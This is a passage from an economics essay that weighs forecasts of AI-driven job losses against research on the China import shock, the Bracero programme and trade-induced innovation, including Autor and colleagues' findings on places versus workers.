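EIG also gives arguments against its own view. AI could take jobs much faster than Chinese imports did, since replacing an office worker might be as simple as installing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. It could also take many more jobs, because the broadest group of workers exposed to AI is 5.7 times as large, as a share of the workforce, as the group most exposed to Chinese imports. If most of the workers exposed to AI lost their jobs quickly, they would spend less, which would put many others out of work.

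EIG finds this unlikely, partly because AI needs a lot of hardware. Data centres take time to build and face political opposition, and the price of information-processing equipment has been rising at its fastest pace since 1959. Ozimek expects that if firms tried to replace 5, 10 or 15 million workers, the prices of AI and energy would rise and slow them down. A hardware shortage would only postpone the losses, but the delay would still help because more jobs could end through retirement and fewer through layoffs.

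If the losses came anyway, EIG thinks they would be easier to counter because they would be widespread, and interest-rate cuts can offset a nationwide fall in spending. But Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, warned that the Fed may be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. In an ordinary recession, people lose work because customers have stopped buying, and cheaper loans bring the customers back. If AI has taken over an accountant's work, however, her old employer may already have all the customers it needs. Extra spending would then raise prices or pay for more AI without bringing back her job. Cook thinks education and workforce policy may be better suited to the problem.

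The two positions are partly compatible. Lower rates could protect the cooks and roofers who would otherwise lose work when the accountant stops spending, and such losses may have caused much of the damage in Youngstown. But lower rates would help the accountant herself much less.

The Fed also needs room to cut interest rates. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that in November the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, acknowledged that AI could lead to widespread job loss. Yet many of his colleagues then favoured raising rates, and many blamed building data centres for accelerating inflation. EIG expects pressure on hardware prices to slow AI down, but that pressure could therefore also make the Fed slower to help.

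Finally, EIG argues that AI capable of replacing so many people would make the economy grow quickly. That growth would increase demand for other workers and help pay for measures such as a wage subsidy, which Ozimek favours. The factory towns had no such boom around them when their plants closed.

*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, provides some support for this view with a model in which workers can retrain. In a simulation of 20 years of improvement in AI, including a ninefold increase in exposure and a 90% fall in the cost of adopting it, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%. That limit is still well above the 4.3% rate that Cook cited in February 2026. The long-run result is also little guide to a shock that arrives in two or three years, before many people have had time to retrain.

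EIG concedes that a shock large enough to upend the labour market overnight would have no precedent, and that comparing it with the China shock would be pointless. EIG's optimism is easiest to accept for a milder shock, where some professionals lose their jobs while most employers of professionals are still hiring.

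## The view that cheap labour did the harm and technology will repair it

Digital Planet and EIG disagree about how much harm AI will do, but both treat AI as the possible source of harm. JD Vance blames cheap labour for the damage to factory regions and expects AI to help repair it. He argued this in March 2025 to technology entrepreneurs at the American Dynamism Summit. Critics had suggested that the populists and the technology enthusiasts among Donald Trump's supporters wanted incompatible things. Vance replied that he belonged to both groups and that 40 years of bad policy had failed them both.

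### Two mistakes about globalisation

In Vance's account, American leaders got two things wrong. They assumed that a rich country could keep product design and send the manufacturing abroad, as Apple did with the iPhone. They expected people who lost factory jobs to learn to design things or write software. But designers and manufacturers work closely together and share know-how and sometimes key employees, so the places that do the manufacturing "get awfully good at the designing of things". Countries that began with the simple work then competed for the better work too.

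The other mistake, in Vance's view, was to rely on cheap labour, which he calls a "crutch". He argues that a firm that can cut its costs by paying people less has little reason to invent or buy better machines. He treats offshoring and immigration as two forms of this reliance, since a firm can either move its plant to a low-wage country or hire low-wage immigrants at home. He takes no position on the minimum wage, but he is pleased that expensive labour leads McDonald's to install kiosks.

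On this account, globalisation rather than automation harmed the factory regions, because the steam engine and Ford's assembly line raised pay by making an hour of work more valuable. Vance accepts that innovation sometimes disrupts the labour market, but he expects it, including AI, to raise wages in the long run. He proposes tariffs, a crackdown on illegal immigration, cheaper energy, and tax breaks for factories and research. He argues that with tariffs protecting the car industry, robots and cheap energy would let American workers build cars at a competitive price.

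Youngstown fits this account badly. By Vance's reasoning, its steelworkers' high wages should have pushed the owners to modernise, but the mills were old when they closed. The company also planned to concentrate production near Chicago, where labour was not cheap either.

### Slok's case for trade and AI together

Torsten Slok is as hopeful about AI as Vance is, but he thinks trade with China was very good for American business. In a May post for Apollo (2026), he argues that growth in services, exports and new businesses offset much of the damage to manufacturing after 2001 and kept national unemployment low. Cheaper Chinese inputs helped American firms to grow and hire. For example, a maker of air conditioners could buy cheaper motors, cut its prices and sell more machines. Slok expects AI to bring similar gains, and notes that half of all job growth since 1980 has been in occupations that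 did not exist then.

Vance and Slok therefore agree about AI and disagree about trade. If Slok is right about trade, Vance's tariffs would deprive American factories of inputs that made them more productive. Slok also compares AI with the China shock, which is an alarming comparison if Vance is right about trade.

The numbers behind Slok's view of trade are weak evidence for it. Rogelberg reports that real value added in American manufacturing, roughly its output minus the cost of materials and parts, rose by 50% from 2001 to 2024. That is about 1.8% a year, and the figure alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from Chinese inputs. Output can also rise while jobs disappear, as they did in American factories. The low national unemployment rate is not much better evidence, because a national average hides what happened in Hickory, and people who give up looking for work do not count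 as unemployed.

Slok's comparison works best for firms that bought from China. David Autor has pointed out that American firms experienced the China shock as purely negative, because a competitor was suddenly charging much less. Many of them will experience AI as a rise in their own productivity, as the air-conditioner maker did with its cheap motors, but their workers may not benefit.

### Farm work after the Mexicans left

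The end of the Bracero programme came close to testing Vance's claim that cheap labour slows invention. From 1942 to 1964 the programme brought Mexicans to the United States for seasonal farm work, nearly half a million a year at its height. Congress let it expire at the end of 1964, with the stated aim of raising wages and employment for American farm workers. People who share Vance's view still cite the result. An opinion piece in The Federalist (2026) argues that American agriculture became more productive and innovative after the braceros left, and calls for phasing out today's farm-worker visa, the H-2A, over five to eight years.

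Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. They could not detect any effect of the braceros' exclusion on the pay or employment of American farm workers. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), reports that between 1964 and 1969 average farm wages rose by roughly 14% in the states that had used braceros, whether many or few, and by about 21% in the states that had used none. There is little sign of the promised pay rise in these figures, but the states may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove that sending the Mexican workers home held wages down.

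Farmers bought machines instead of paying more, and mechanised faster in tomatoes, sugar beet and cotton. Production of tomatoes and cotton fell only slightly and briefly. Production of crops that had no good machine tended to fall further and stay down. The study did not test whether the overall change raised or lowered American productivity.

Those farmers were mostly adopting machines that already existed, whereas Vance's claim is about invention. The economist San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, looked at invention directly. He took 16 crops and searched the text of patents for their names, which gave him 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing between 1948 and 1985. Foreign workers had supplied 55% of the seasonal labour in lettuce but only 2% in tobacco. If scarce labour encourages invention, patents for lettuce should have risen more than patents for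 tobacco once the workers were gone. His model is

$$\ln E[N_{it}] = \beta\,F_i\,\text{post}_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t$$

where *N* is the number of patents for crop *i* in year *t*, *F* is the crop's share of foreign workers in 1964, and "post" equals 1 after the programme ended and 0 before. The last two terms allow for permanent differences between crops and for changes that affected all crops in the same year.

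San estimates β at about 3.26, so each extra percentage point of foreign labour meant about 3.3% more patents after the programme ended. A crop with a share 20 points higher than another's therefore had about 92% more patents than it would otherwise have had. The effect peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least 15. When San weighted patents by how often later ones cited them, a rough measure of quality, the effect fell to 2.3% per point.

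Cheap labour seems to have held back invention in American farming, as Vance would expect, but the inventions it held back were largely of a kind that needs fewer workers. San distinguishes technology that replaces labour, such as a tomato harvester, from technology that makes labour produce more, such as a better fertiliser. In theory, scarce labour encourages the first kind and discourages the second, because there are fewer workers to use the second kind. His results fit this, since patents rose most for tasks that had needed the most labour.

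Vance wants a shortage of labour to lead to technology that makes workers more valuable. After the bracero programme for Mexican farm workers ended in 1964, the shortage mostly led farms to use harvesting machines, and the remaining workers had no measurable gain in pay within five years. Farm owners did not clearly gain either. In participating states, farm values fell more in the counties that had depended more on foreign workers.

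The farm evidence also concerns only low-skilled immigration. Skilled immigrants, such as engineers on H-1B visas, may do some of the inventing themselves. Vance's comparison with Canada and Britain cannot establish whether immigration slows productivity growth across whole economies, because productivity growth has also been weak in Japan, which admitted far fewer immigrants.

### Did Chinese imports make firms more inventive?

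Offshoring and imports could either increase or reduce invention. A firm facing cheaper Chinese goods might develop something better to escape the competition, or it might lose so much profit that it cuts research. Vance's argument requires the second effect to be stronger, at least in the United States.

The best-known evidence for the first effect is *Trade Induced Technical Change* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015), which followed firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. Imports might rise in an industry because its technology was already changing, so the researchers used a change in trade rules to separate cause from effect. After China joined the World Trade Organization, rich countries removed their quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing. The researchers compared firms making products that had been under tight quotas with firms making products that had not.

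In the industries most exposed to Chinese imports, surviving firms took out more patents, bought more computers per worker and became more productive. Firms with little technology shrank or closed, and work moved to more advanced ones. The two effects were about equal in size and together accounted for almost 15% of the increase in patents, computer use and productivity in the European countries studied between 2000 and 2007. But employment fell, and so did the share of unskilled workers. Even if Chinese imports modernised European industry, the people who lost factory jobs did not necessarily benefit.

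The finding on patents has since run into trouble. Most firms take out no patents in a given year, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bloom and his co-authors added one to every firm's count before calculating growth. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change*, showed what this does to textile firms:

| Textile firms | Patents per firm, 2000 | Patents per firm, 2005 | Change | Change after adding one |
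|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products under tight quotas | 0.72 | 0.042 | −94% | −39% |
| Other products | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% | −63% |

Patents fell by the same percentage in both groups, mostly because the later applications were still pending when the data were collected. Adding one to the patent counts made the firms that now faced more Chinese competition look as if they had done better. The original study included a check that should have avoided this problem, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. When they corrected the errors one at a time, the positive link between Chinese imports and patents disappeared, and it became negative in the version the original researchers had meant to run.

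*A reply to Campbell and Mau* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2021) answers that the criticism concerned only one of the original study's nine results. The others included the effects on computer use and productivity, and the movement of work towards more advanced firms. That is a fair defence of the study as a whole, but the criticised result, on patents, was its most direct measure of invention. The European evidence is now stronger for the claim that import competition makes firms modernise than for the claim that it makes them invent.

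The evidence for the United States is closer to what Vance says. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, 2020) matched more than 170,000 patents by American inventors to 6,081 publicly traded companies. They compared industries with faster and slower growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. To isolate the growth that came from China's own rise, they used China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries.

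A simple comparison across broad sectors would have been misleading here too, because it seemed to link Chinese imports with more invention. Patents in computing were already booming before Chinese computers arrived, while patents in chemicals were flat and chemical imports from China stayed low. Once the researchers allowed for these older trends, each extra percentage point of the market that went to Chinese imports reduced a firm's patents by a little over 1% and its research spending by about the same proportion. In an industry with exposure one standard deviation higher, patents fell by roughly 10% to 14%. The researchers got similar results when they measured exposure through changes in tariff policy or the end of the textile quotas.

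Firms that were already less profitable and had less machinery per worker tended to suffer most. Autor and his co-authors suggest that this may explain the contrast with Europe, where weaker firms are closer to the leaders and so may have a better chance of escaping competition by inventing something. That was a reasonable guess in 2020, but after Campbell and Mau's correction there may be much less contrast to explain.

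The American result supports Vance's conclusion more than his reasoning. He says that design follows manufacturing abroad because the two benefit from being close together. In the patent study, firms invented less because Chinese competitors took their sales, and research shrank roughly in line with the rest of their business. The study also doesn't show that the lost inventions moved to China. It measures competition from Chinese goods, and a firm that sends its own production to China may behave differently, as Apple does in still designing its phones in California.

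Vance can point to more recent events. In August 2026 Slok himself wrote in a note for Apollo (2026) that a second China shock had begun, with China now dominant in advanced products such as electric cars and semiconductors. Fortune (2026) reports that American companies also face increasingly sophisticated Chinese rivals in industrial robots. China once assembled other people's designs and has clearly moved on to more advanced work. But Slok attributes this to industrial policy and overcapacity, so it is uncertain how much China learned from manufacturing those designs. His note also makes his earlier optimism about trade harder to apply to the future, because an American carmaker gains less from cheap Chinese parts if it is losing customers to Chinese cars.

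### The bank tellers

Vance uses the cash machine as an example of technology helping workers. In the 1970s many people feared that it would replace bank tellers. He says that it made them more productive instead, and that more people now work in "customer service in the financial sector" than when the machine appeared. He adds that their jobs are more interesting and better paid.

For several decades the number of tellers did hold up. Each branch needed fewer of them, so branches cost less to run and banks opened more. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 550,000 tellers in 2010 and only about 350,000 in 2023. Online and mobile banking probably explain much of the decline, because they let customers do most of their banking without visiting a branch, whereas cash machines took over just one of a teller's tasks.

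Vance's exact words may still be true, since "customer service" includes call centres and other work away from the counter. But that would not help a teller in a small town whose branch closes while the bank hires in another state. The example is also a poor guide to the long run if it stops around 2010, because one technology helped keep tellers in work for a generation before another removed much of the need for them.

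### If AI replaces workers instead of assisting them

Slok uses the Jevons paradox to explain how a technology can save labour and still create jobs. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because power became cheaper and people used much more of it. Slok thinks the same will happen with some office work. Rogelberg gives the example of radiologists, whose number in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade, although AI now does parts of their work.

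Whether this happens depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each job to a fraction *a* of what it was, and prices fall by the same proportion. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of that response, employment changes by the factor

$$\frac{L'}{L} = a^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If AI halves the work in a tax return and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5, people buy so many more returns that employment rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, employment falls by 29%. Most people need only one tax return a year however cheap it becomes, but they might want far more software or medical advice.

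The formula applies only if people still do the remaining half of the work. If AI can do the whole tax return, extra demand creates more work for AI and none for accountants. The growth in the number of radiologists is good evidence about software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to check, but much weaker evidence about software that reads the scan and writes the report alone.

Vance says that technology "should be something that enhances, rather than supplants, the value of labor". He hopes firms will build that kind of AI, but his own policies may push them towards AI that replaces workers. Tariffs and limits on immigration make labour scarcer, and after 1964 scarce labour led inventors to find ways to replace workers. If Vance succeeds in reducing the supply of cheap labour, employers will have more reason to buy AI that does the whole job.

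San suggests that this process could slow itself down. If AI puts many people out of work, labour becomes cheaper, and firms have less reason to automate further. This could limit unemployment, but workers would be keeping their jobs by accepting the low pay that Vance wants to end. The effect would also be weak if AI became cheaper faster than wages fell.

New occupations may still appear, as they have since 1980, but the gains could go to newcomers and to other places. In the patent research that Papanikolaou described, they often went to newcomers. Vance does not explain why the gains would reach Hickory or Youngstown. A new car plant full of robots could be very productive and employ few people, and robots have reduced employment in some factory regions.

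Vance rules out the most obvious alternative, taxing the gains from AI and giving people money. He told his audience about a dinner in Silicon Valley in 2016 or 2017, where he said he worried that displaced workers would lose the dignity and purpose of a job even if they had enough to live on. A technology executive replied that "fully immersive gaming" would take its place. If Vance is right that neither welfare nor games can replace a job, then his whole argument depends on AI leaving people with work to do.

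## What import competition did to places and to the workers in them

Digital Planet, EIG and Vance all draw on what happened to American factory regions after Chinese imports arrived. Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured the damage up to 2007 in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They extended the comparison to 2019 in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* and found that the damage had lasted. *Places versus people*, which they wrote with two other economists, followed individual workers as well as places. It found that by 2019 the places exposed to the imports had more than replaced their lost jobs, but most of the new jobs paid less and went to other people.

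### Trade exposure in two invented towns

All three studies compare commuting zones by their trade exposure, which weights the growth of Chinese imports in each industry by that industry's share of local jobs. Suppose two invented towns, Ashby and Barton, each have 20% of their jobs in manufacturing. Ashby mostly makes furniture and Barton mostly processes food. Over a decade, their exposure comes to:

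| Industry | Growth in Chinese imports (% of US market) | Share of Ashby's jobs | Adds to Ashby's exposure | Share of Barton's jobs | Adds to Barton's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 30 | 10% | 3.0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Toys | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 0% | 0 |
| Machinery | 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Food | 0 | 0% | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| All other work | 0 | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 4.5 | 100% | 1.0 |

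Barton would be close to the real average, which Autor and colleagues put at 0.89 points per decade between 2000 and 2012. Ashby would be an extreme case, since a zone at the 75th percentile had an exposure of only 1.17.

The towns have equally large factory workforces, so their exposure differs only because of what they make. In the real data, too, the size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained only about a quarter of the variation in exposure. This lets the researchers adjust for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so that in effect they compare Ashby with Barton and not with a university town that has no factories. Without the adjustment, they would blame China for everything that hurt American factories in those years, including automation.

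The formula leaves out exports. A zone could lose furniture jobs to China and gain jobs making goods for Chinese customers, as happened in Germany, where sales of cars and machine tools to China grew alongside imports. In the United States, exports offset much less of the growth in imports. Between 2000 and 2012, yearly US imports of Chinese manufactured goods grew by $292 billion, while exports of manufactured goods to China grew by $71 billion.

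### Why the studies use Chinese exports to other countries

Imports from China can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with China, which makes it hard to measure the harm from Chinese competition. If Americans build more houses, they will buy more Chinese furniture, but they may also buy more from the factories in Hickory. Imports and local jobs would then grow together, and Chinese competition would look less harmful than it was. But if American furniture makers were failing because of bad management, Chinese firms might pick up their customers, and we would overestimate the harm from imports.

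To avoid both errors, the researchers use an instrument, which is something that moves with Chinese imports to the United States but should not affect American factory jobs in any other way. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If sales of Chinese furniture rise in Denmark, Japan and the United States at the same time, the most likely reason is that Chinese factories have become better or cheaper, since bad management in North Carolina would not explain the sales in Denmark.

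The calculation has two stages. The researchers first use the eight countries' imports to predict how exposed each American zone would be. For this they take local job shares from ten years earlier, in case firms had already begun to react to Chinese competition. They then relate the predicted exposure to what happened in each zone:

$$\Delta Y_{i,t} = \mu_t + \beta_t\,\widehat{\Delta IP}_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

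Δ*Y* is the change in an outcome, such as the share of adults who work in factories, between 2000 and year *t*. Δ*IP*, with a hat, is the predicted exposure of zone *i*. *X* is the set of factors the estimate adjusts for, including manufacturing's share of local jobs and the part of the country. β is the effect of exposure. The two later studies estimate it separately for every end year up to 2019 to see whether the damage grows or fades.

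The instrument would fail if something other than China were hurting the same industries in all the rich countries. If young people everywhere had stopped wanting to make furniture, for example, Chinese firms would have filled the gap, and the method would wrongly attribute the decline to them. Autor and colleagues thought such a common cause unlikely because China was reforming so fast. They also got similar results from a different measure based on a model of trade flows. In most later tests, a zone's future exposure did not predict how it had fared before the imports came.

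They did not apply the method to Mexico. Much of the growth in Mexican exports came from American firms moving work there, so it is hard to isolate the part that did not depend on American decisions. The best evidence on import competition is therefore less informative about offshoring in the strict sense.

The method also measures only differences between places. If Chinese imports eliminated 500 jobs in Ashby and 100 in Barton, β reflects the difference of 400. So a positive result for some kind of job does not mean that Chinese imports created such jobs nationwide.

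### Damage that outlasted its cause

Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing jobs fell by 4.5% more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. In the more exposed zone, the share of working-age people with a job also fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and average weekly pay fell by 0.8% more. Spending per person on unemployment, disability and income support rose by 2% to 3.5% more.

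In the affected zones, disability payments per person rose by more than thirty times as many dollars as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance is temporary, as the payments to Youngstown's steelworkers were, but most people who start receiving disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die. A laid-off worker on disability benefits has some income, but has usually left the labour market for good.

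In 2013 it was still reasonable to expect a recovery, since people might need more than a few years to change trades or move. Autor and colleagues looked again in 2021, about a decade after Chinese competition had levelled off. The competition had not shifted to Vietnam and other poorer Asian countries, whose share of US manufacturing imports rose only from 2.6% in 2010 to 3.8% in 2018.

Import competition did lasting harm. Over the period to 2019, it lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual fall, though other economists dispute the size of such estimates. It lowered the overall employment rate by 86% as much, so other jobs in the same area made up for little of the loss. Income per person also fell. Government payments replaced little of the lost income, and most of the extra money came through Social Security pensions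 and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

Cheaper Chinese goods helped consumers everywhere, including in the factory towns. But 6.3% of Americans still ended up with lower real incomes, according to *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the 2021 research published by SCCEI, a centre at Stanford University. Autor and colleagues do not conclude that free trade makes a country poorer. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that the research instead raised the question of how to stop trade from leaving pockets of hardship.

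Zones with few graduates and zones that depended on a narrow set of industries did worst. This supports EIG's view that educated places recover better, at least when the shock hits factory work.

The researchers also compared the China shock with the decline of coal mining. Employment rates in coal regions were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980, although the effects were smaller than those of Chinese imports. So lasting local harm can come from causes other than trade, as Youngstown's decline also suggested.

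### Places that regained their jobs

For *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues linked the records that employers file for unemployment insurance to census and tax data. The records cover nearly all private employees in 43 states and show where each worked in every year from 2000 to 2019. The researchers left out the zone around San Jose, EIG's favourite example of recovery, because its growth in highly paid work outside manufacturing was so unusual that it might have distorted the results.

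The results compare a zone of average exposure with one whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. That was a large shock but not a rare one, since Autor and colleagues calculate that 36% of manufacturing workers faced a shock of at least that size. The first three rows of the table are in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000:

| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
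|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Employment rate | −1.36 | −0.98 |

Manufacturing employment never recovered, and its losses were still growing in 2019. Factories employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.38 percentage points is about 13% of factory jobs. More than 90% of the loss came from the most exposed third of manufacturing, which included textiles, furniture, toys and electronics.

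The losses also fell disproportionately on women and Black workers. Women held 32% of manufacturing jobs in 2000 but about half of those that disappeared, partly because so many worked in textiles and clothing. Black workers held 9% of the jobs and suffered about 18% of the loss.

Other jobs grew too slowly to make up for the losses during the first decade. They caught up in 2013 and then grew quickly. Nearly half of the increase was in health and education, including doctors' offices, pharmacies, hospitals and schools. Supermarkets and restaurants also hired many people.

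The size of the recovery is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.11 points runs from just above zero to a little over 4, so exposed places may have gained only slightly more jobs than other places. The estimate of manufacturing job losses is much more precise.

Most of the new jobs were low-paid. The researchers divided all American jobs in 2000 into three equal groups by earnings and kept the same boundaries, adjusted for inflation, in later years. By 2019, the number of jobs in the lowest group had grown by 1.31 percentage points of the initial working-age population, and the number in the other two groups combined had grown by 0.80. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs had been in the middle or top group.

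The top group grew by only 0.12 points because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Graduates gained 0.92 points of well-paid work, while people without a four-year degree lost 0.79. The town's well-paid jobs had become much scarcer for a machinist who never went to college, even though its hospital was hiring.

A fall in average earnings might just mean that the new workers were less experienced. To test this, the researchers used estimates of each industry's pay premium, which is how much it pays compared with what similar workers earn elsewhere. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries with above-average premiums, compared with 39% of other workers. All of the net job growth in the exposed zones was in industries with below-average premiums, so the new jobs paid less for the same kind of worker.

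### What happened to the factory workers

To measure the effects on people, the researchers took everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and was still under 65 in 2019, and compared those from more and less exposed zones. The figures below are percentages of these workers and not of the whole population:

| Where they were in 2019 | Effect of one standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing in the same zone | −1.19 |
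| Other work in the same zone | +2.49 |
| Work in another zone | −1.63 |
| No recorded job | +0.33 |

The changes add up to zero because every worker is counted in one of the categories. The rise in joblessness was close to one point in 2010, but by 2019 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the lasting change was in where people worked, with more in local jobs outside manufacturing and fewer in another part of the country.

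Economists had expected people to move away from the exposed zones. Autor and colleagues offer several explanations for why people stayed, without choosing between them. Some could not afford to move or did not want to leave their families. Others had reason to stay because housing in the exposed zones became cheaper, while benefits were worth as much there as anywhere else. And a furniture worker might have found that other furniture towns were in the same trouble. Digital Planet has a similar fear for a programmer who leaves San Jose.

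The effects varied with workers' earnings in 2000. Workers in the lowest-paid third of all earners that year were 0.88 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2019, and 1.56 points less likely to have risen into the top third. Those in the middle third were 1.92 points less likely to have reached the top third. About two thirds of that effect came from people who were still in local manufacturing, so even workers who kept a factory job missed out on pay rises. Workers who began in the top third had nearly caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

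This agrees with *Trade Adjustment* and gives EIG some further support, though only for a shock that leaves other kinds of work untouched.

Some of the new jobs were at the same firms that had closed factories. Autor and colleagues cite research finding that 40% of the trade-driven shift of jobs out of manufacturing took place inside existing firms. A firm might close a plant in the South and hire designers, managers or marketing staff in a richer, better-educated city. Many firms did keep design work in the United States, as Vance says American leaders expected, but workers from the closed plants rarely got the new jobs.

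### More jobs and a lower employment rate

A town can gain jobs while a smaller share of its people work. The employment rate is the number of people with jobs, *E*, divided by the working-age population, *P*. It falls whenever the population grows faster than employment:

$$\frac{E+\Delta E}{P+\Delta P} < \frac{E}{P} \quad\text{when}\quad \frac{\Delta E}{E} < \frac{\Delta P}{P}$$

Suppose a town has 10,000 working-age adults, of whom 7,500, or 75%, have jobs. It then gains 211 jobs and 420 working-age adults. Now 7,711 of 10,420 adults are working, so the employment rate has fallen to 74% even though more people have jobs.

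The invented figures are close to the estimates in *Places versus people*. By 2019, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to import competition had raised the working-age population by about 5%, or about 3% after adjusting for earlier population trends. The fall in the employment rate was statistically significant in 2010 but not in 2019, so the rate may have partly recovered.

The growth in population is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which found modest net departures of immigrants and of Americans aged 25 to 39 from the exposed zones. The 2021 paper may differ because it adjusted for more of each zone's initial characteristics, including its shares of immigrants and graduates. Both papers found a loss of factory jobs, but the population growth, and therefore some of the extra jobs, may depend more on how the researchers set up the comparison.

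### Recovery through a new generation

Because the employment records follow individuals, Autor and colleagues could divide the change in local jobs according to who came and who went. A plus sign in the table means that a flow raised employment in the exposed zones, either because more people started work there or because fewer left. The figures are again in points of the initial working-age population, for one standard deviation of exposure:

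| Source of the change, 2000 to 2019 | Manufacturing | Other work | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started work, under 18 in 2000 | −0.75 | +2.43 | +1.68 |
| Started work, adult without a recorded job in 2000 | −0.07 | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Came from a job in another zone | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Left for a job in another zone | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| Stopped working before 65 | −0.04 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
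| Reached 65 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Switched between manufacturing and other local work | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Total | −1.38 | +3.49 | +2.11 |

Almost all of the recovery came from people who were new to the American labour market. Many of the young entrants were US-born Hispanics, and about a quarter were immigrants. Most of the adults in the second row were immigrants who found their first American job in an exposed zone. Most of the net new jobs went to graduates, and nearly three quarters went to women. Fewer young white people started work in these places than before.

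Former factory workers contributed very little to the growth. Their moves into other local work account for 0.20 of the 3.49 points, or about 6%. The share of factory workers who switched to such jobs rose by 2.49 points, but factory workers were only about a tenth of working-age adults, so this increase amounts to roughly a quarter of a point for the whole zone.

More than half of the lost factory jobs, 0.75 points out of 1.38, disappeared because firms hired fewer young people, and almost all of the missing hires would have been people without a degree. A plant that stops recruiting can shrink for 20 years without a mass layoff. Digital Planet expects AI to have a similar effect, with firms hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone. If so, a count of people who lose jobs to AI will understate its effect, because it leaves out people who were never hired.

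The researchers found no link between a zone's exposure and the number of children living there in 2000, so the later inflow of young workers does not seem to be explained by local children growing up and finding jobs they would have found whatever happened to trade. The inflow also began a full decade after the shock, which suggests that the young workers were responding to new conditions in these places.

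What attracted them is less clear. Autor and colleagues suspect that low rents, empty commercial buildings and a growing number of retired people helped. Former factory workers who had stayed in town reached 65 and began to receive Social Security and Medicare, which brought in federal money and created demand for doctors, nurses and carers. The clinics hired younger people, who brought children, so the schools needed more teachers. The growth in health and education fits this account well, although the researchers have not tested it directly.

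If the account is right, part of the recovery depended on the age of the workers who were hurt. A factory town with many workers in their fifties could expect this federal money within about a decade. A city with many laid-off programmers in their thirties would wait much longer, unless it found another source of income.

The older workers got little from the recovery beyond better local services. The 2025 working-paper version by Autor and colleagues describes them as people who "age in place" while the town changes around them. Displaced workers therefore did worse than the job totals suggest, and "recovery" in the debate about AI could refer to either places or workers. EIG's claim that educated places will recover better could be right about San Jose or Boston even if the accountants and programmers who lose their jobs there do badly. A policy that attracts new employers to a town may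 likewise help newcomers more than the people whose troubles led to it.

### Health, families and politics

The harm spread well beyond the factories. Research covering the years up to about 2007 found that house prices and local tax revenues fell in exposed places relative to others, and that public services suffered. Digital Planet fears the same sequence in cities that lose office work, and the factory regions provide at least one well-studied case of it. By 2019 the exposed places had gained jobs in schools, but probably more because they had more children than because classrooms were better funded.

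Deaths from drugs and alcohol also rose more in exposed places. Autor and colleagues attribute the increase in "deaths of despair" among working-age adults mainly to drug overdoses among men. Single parenthood also became more common, and more children grew up in poor single-parent households. In a separate study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson linked this to the job prospects of young men, who became less attractive as husbands when factory work disappeared.

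Nobody has yet shown how long these effects lasted. Autor and colleagues include among the open questions what later happened to crime, poverty, public services and mortality in these places, and how the children who grew up there will fare. Some of that harm could outlast the recovery in jobs. A child who was five when the local plant closed in 2003 was 21 in 2019, and may have spent most of their school years in a town with shrinking tax revenue.

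US districts more exposed to import competition became more likely to elect Republicans from the right wing of the party, often in place of moderate Democrats, and Fox News gained viewers there. In Germany, France, Italy and other European countries, places that faced more Chinese competition also moved to the right, and nationalist parties benefited.

Changes in the workforce may have added to the effect of lost income. For each standard deviation of exposure, the odds that a local worker was a US-born white man without a degree fell by about 6% between 2000 and 2019, and by about 8% among workers aged 40 to 64. Men in this group saw their prospects worsen and then saw immigrants and younger people fill the new jobs. The newcomers had mostly not taken factory jobs from them, since manufacturing was still shrinking. But these men could easily connect the two changes, as Vance does when he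 treats imports and immigration as one problem.

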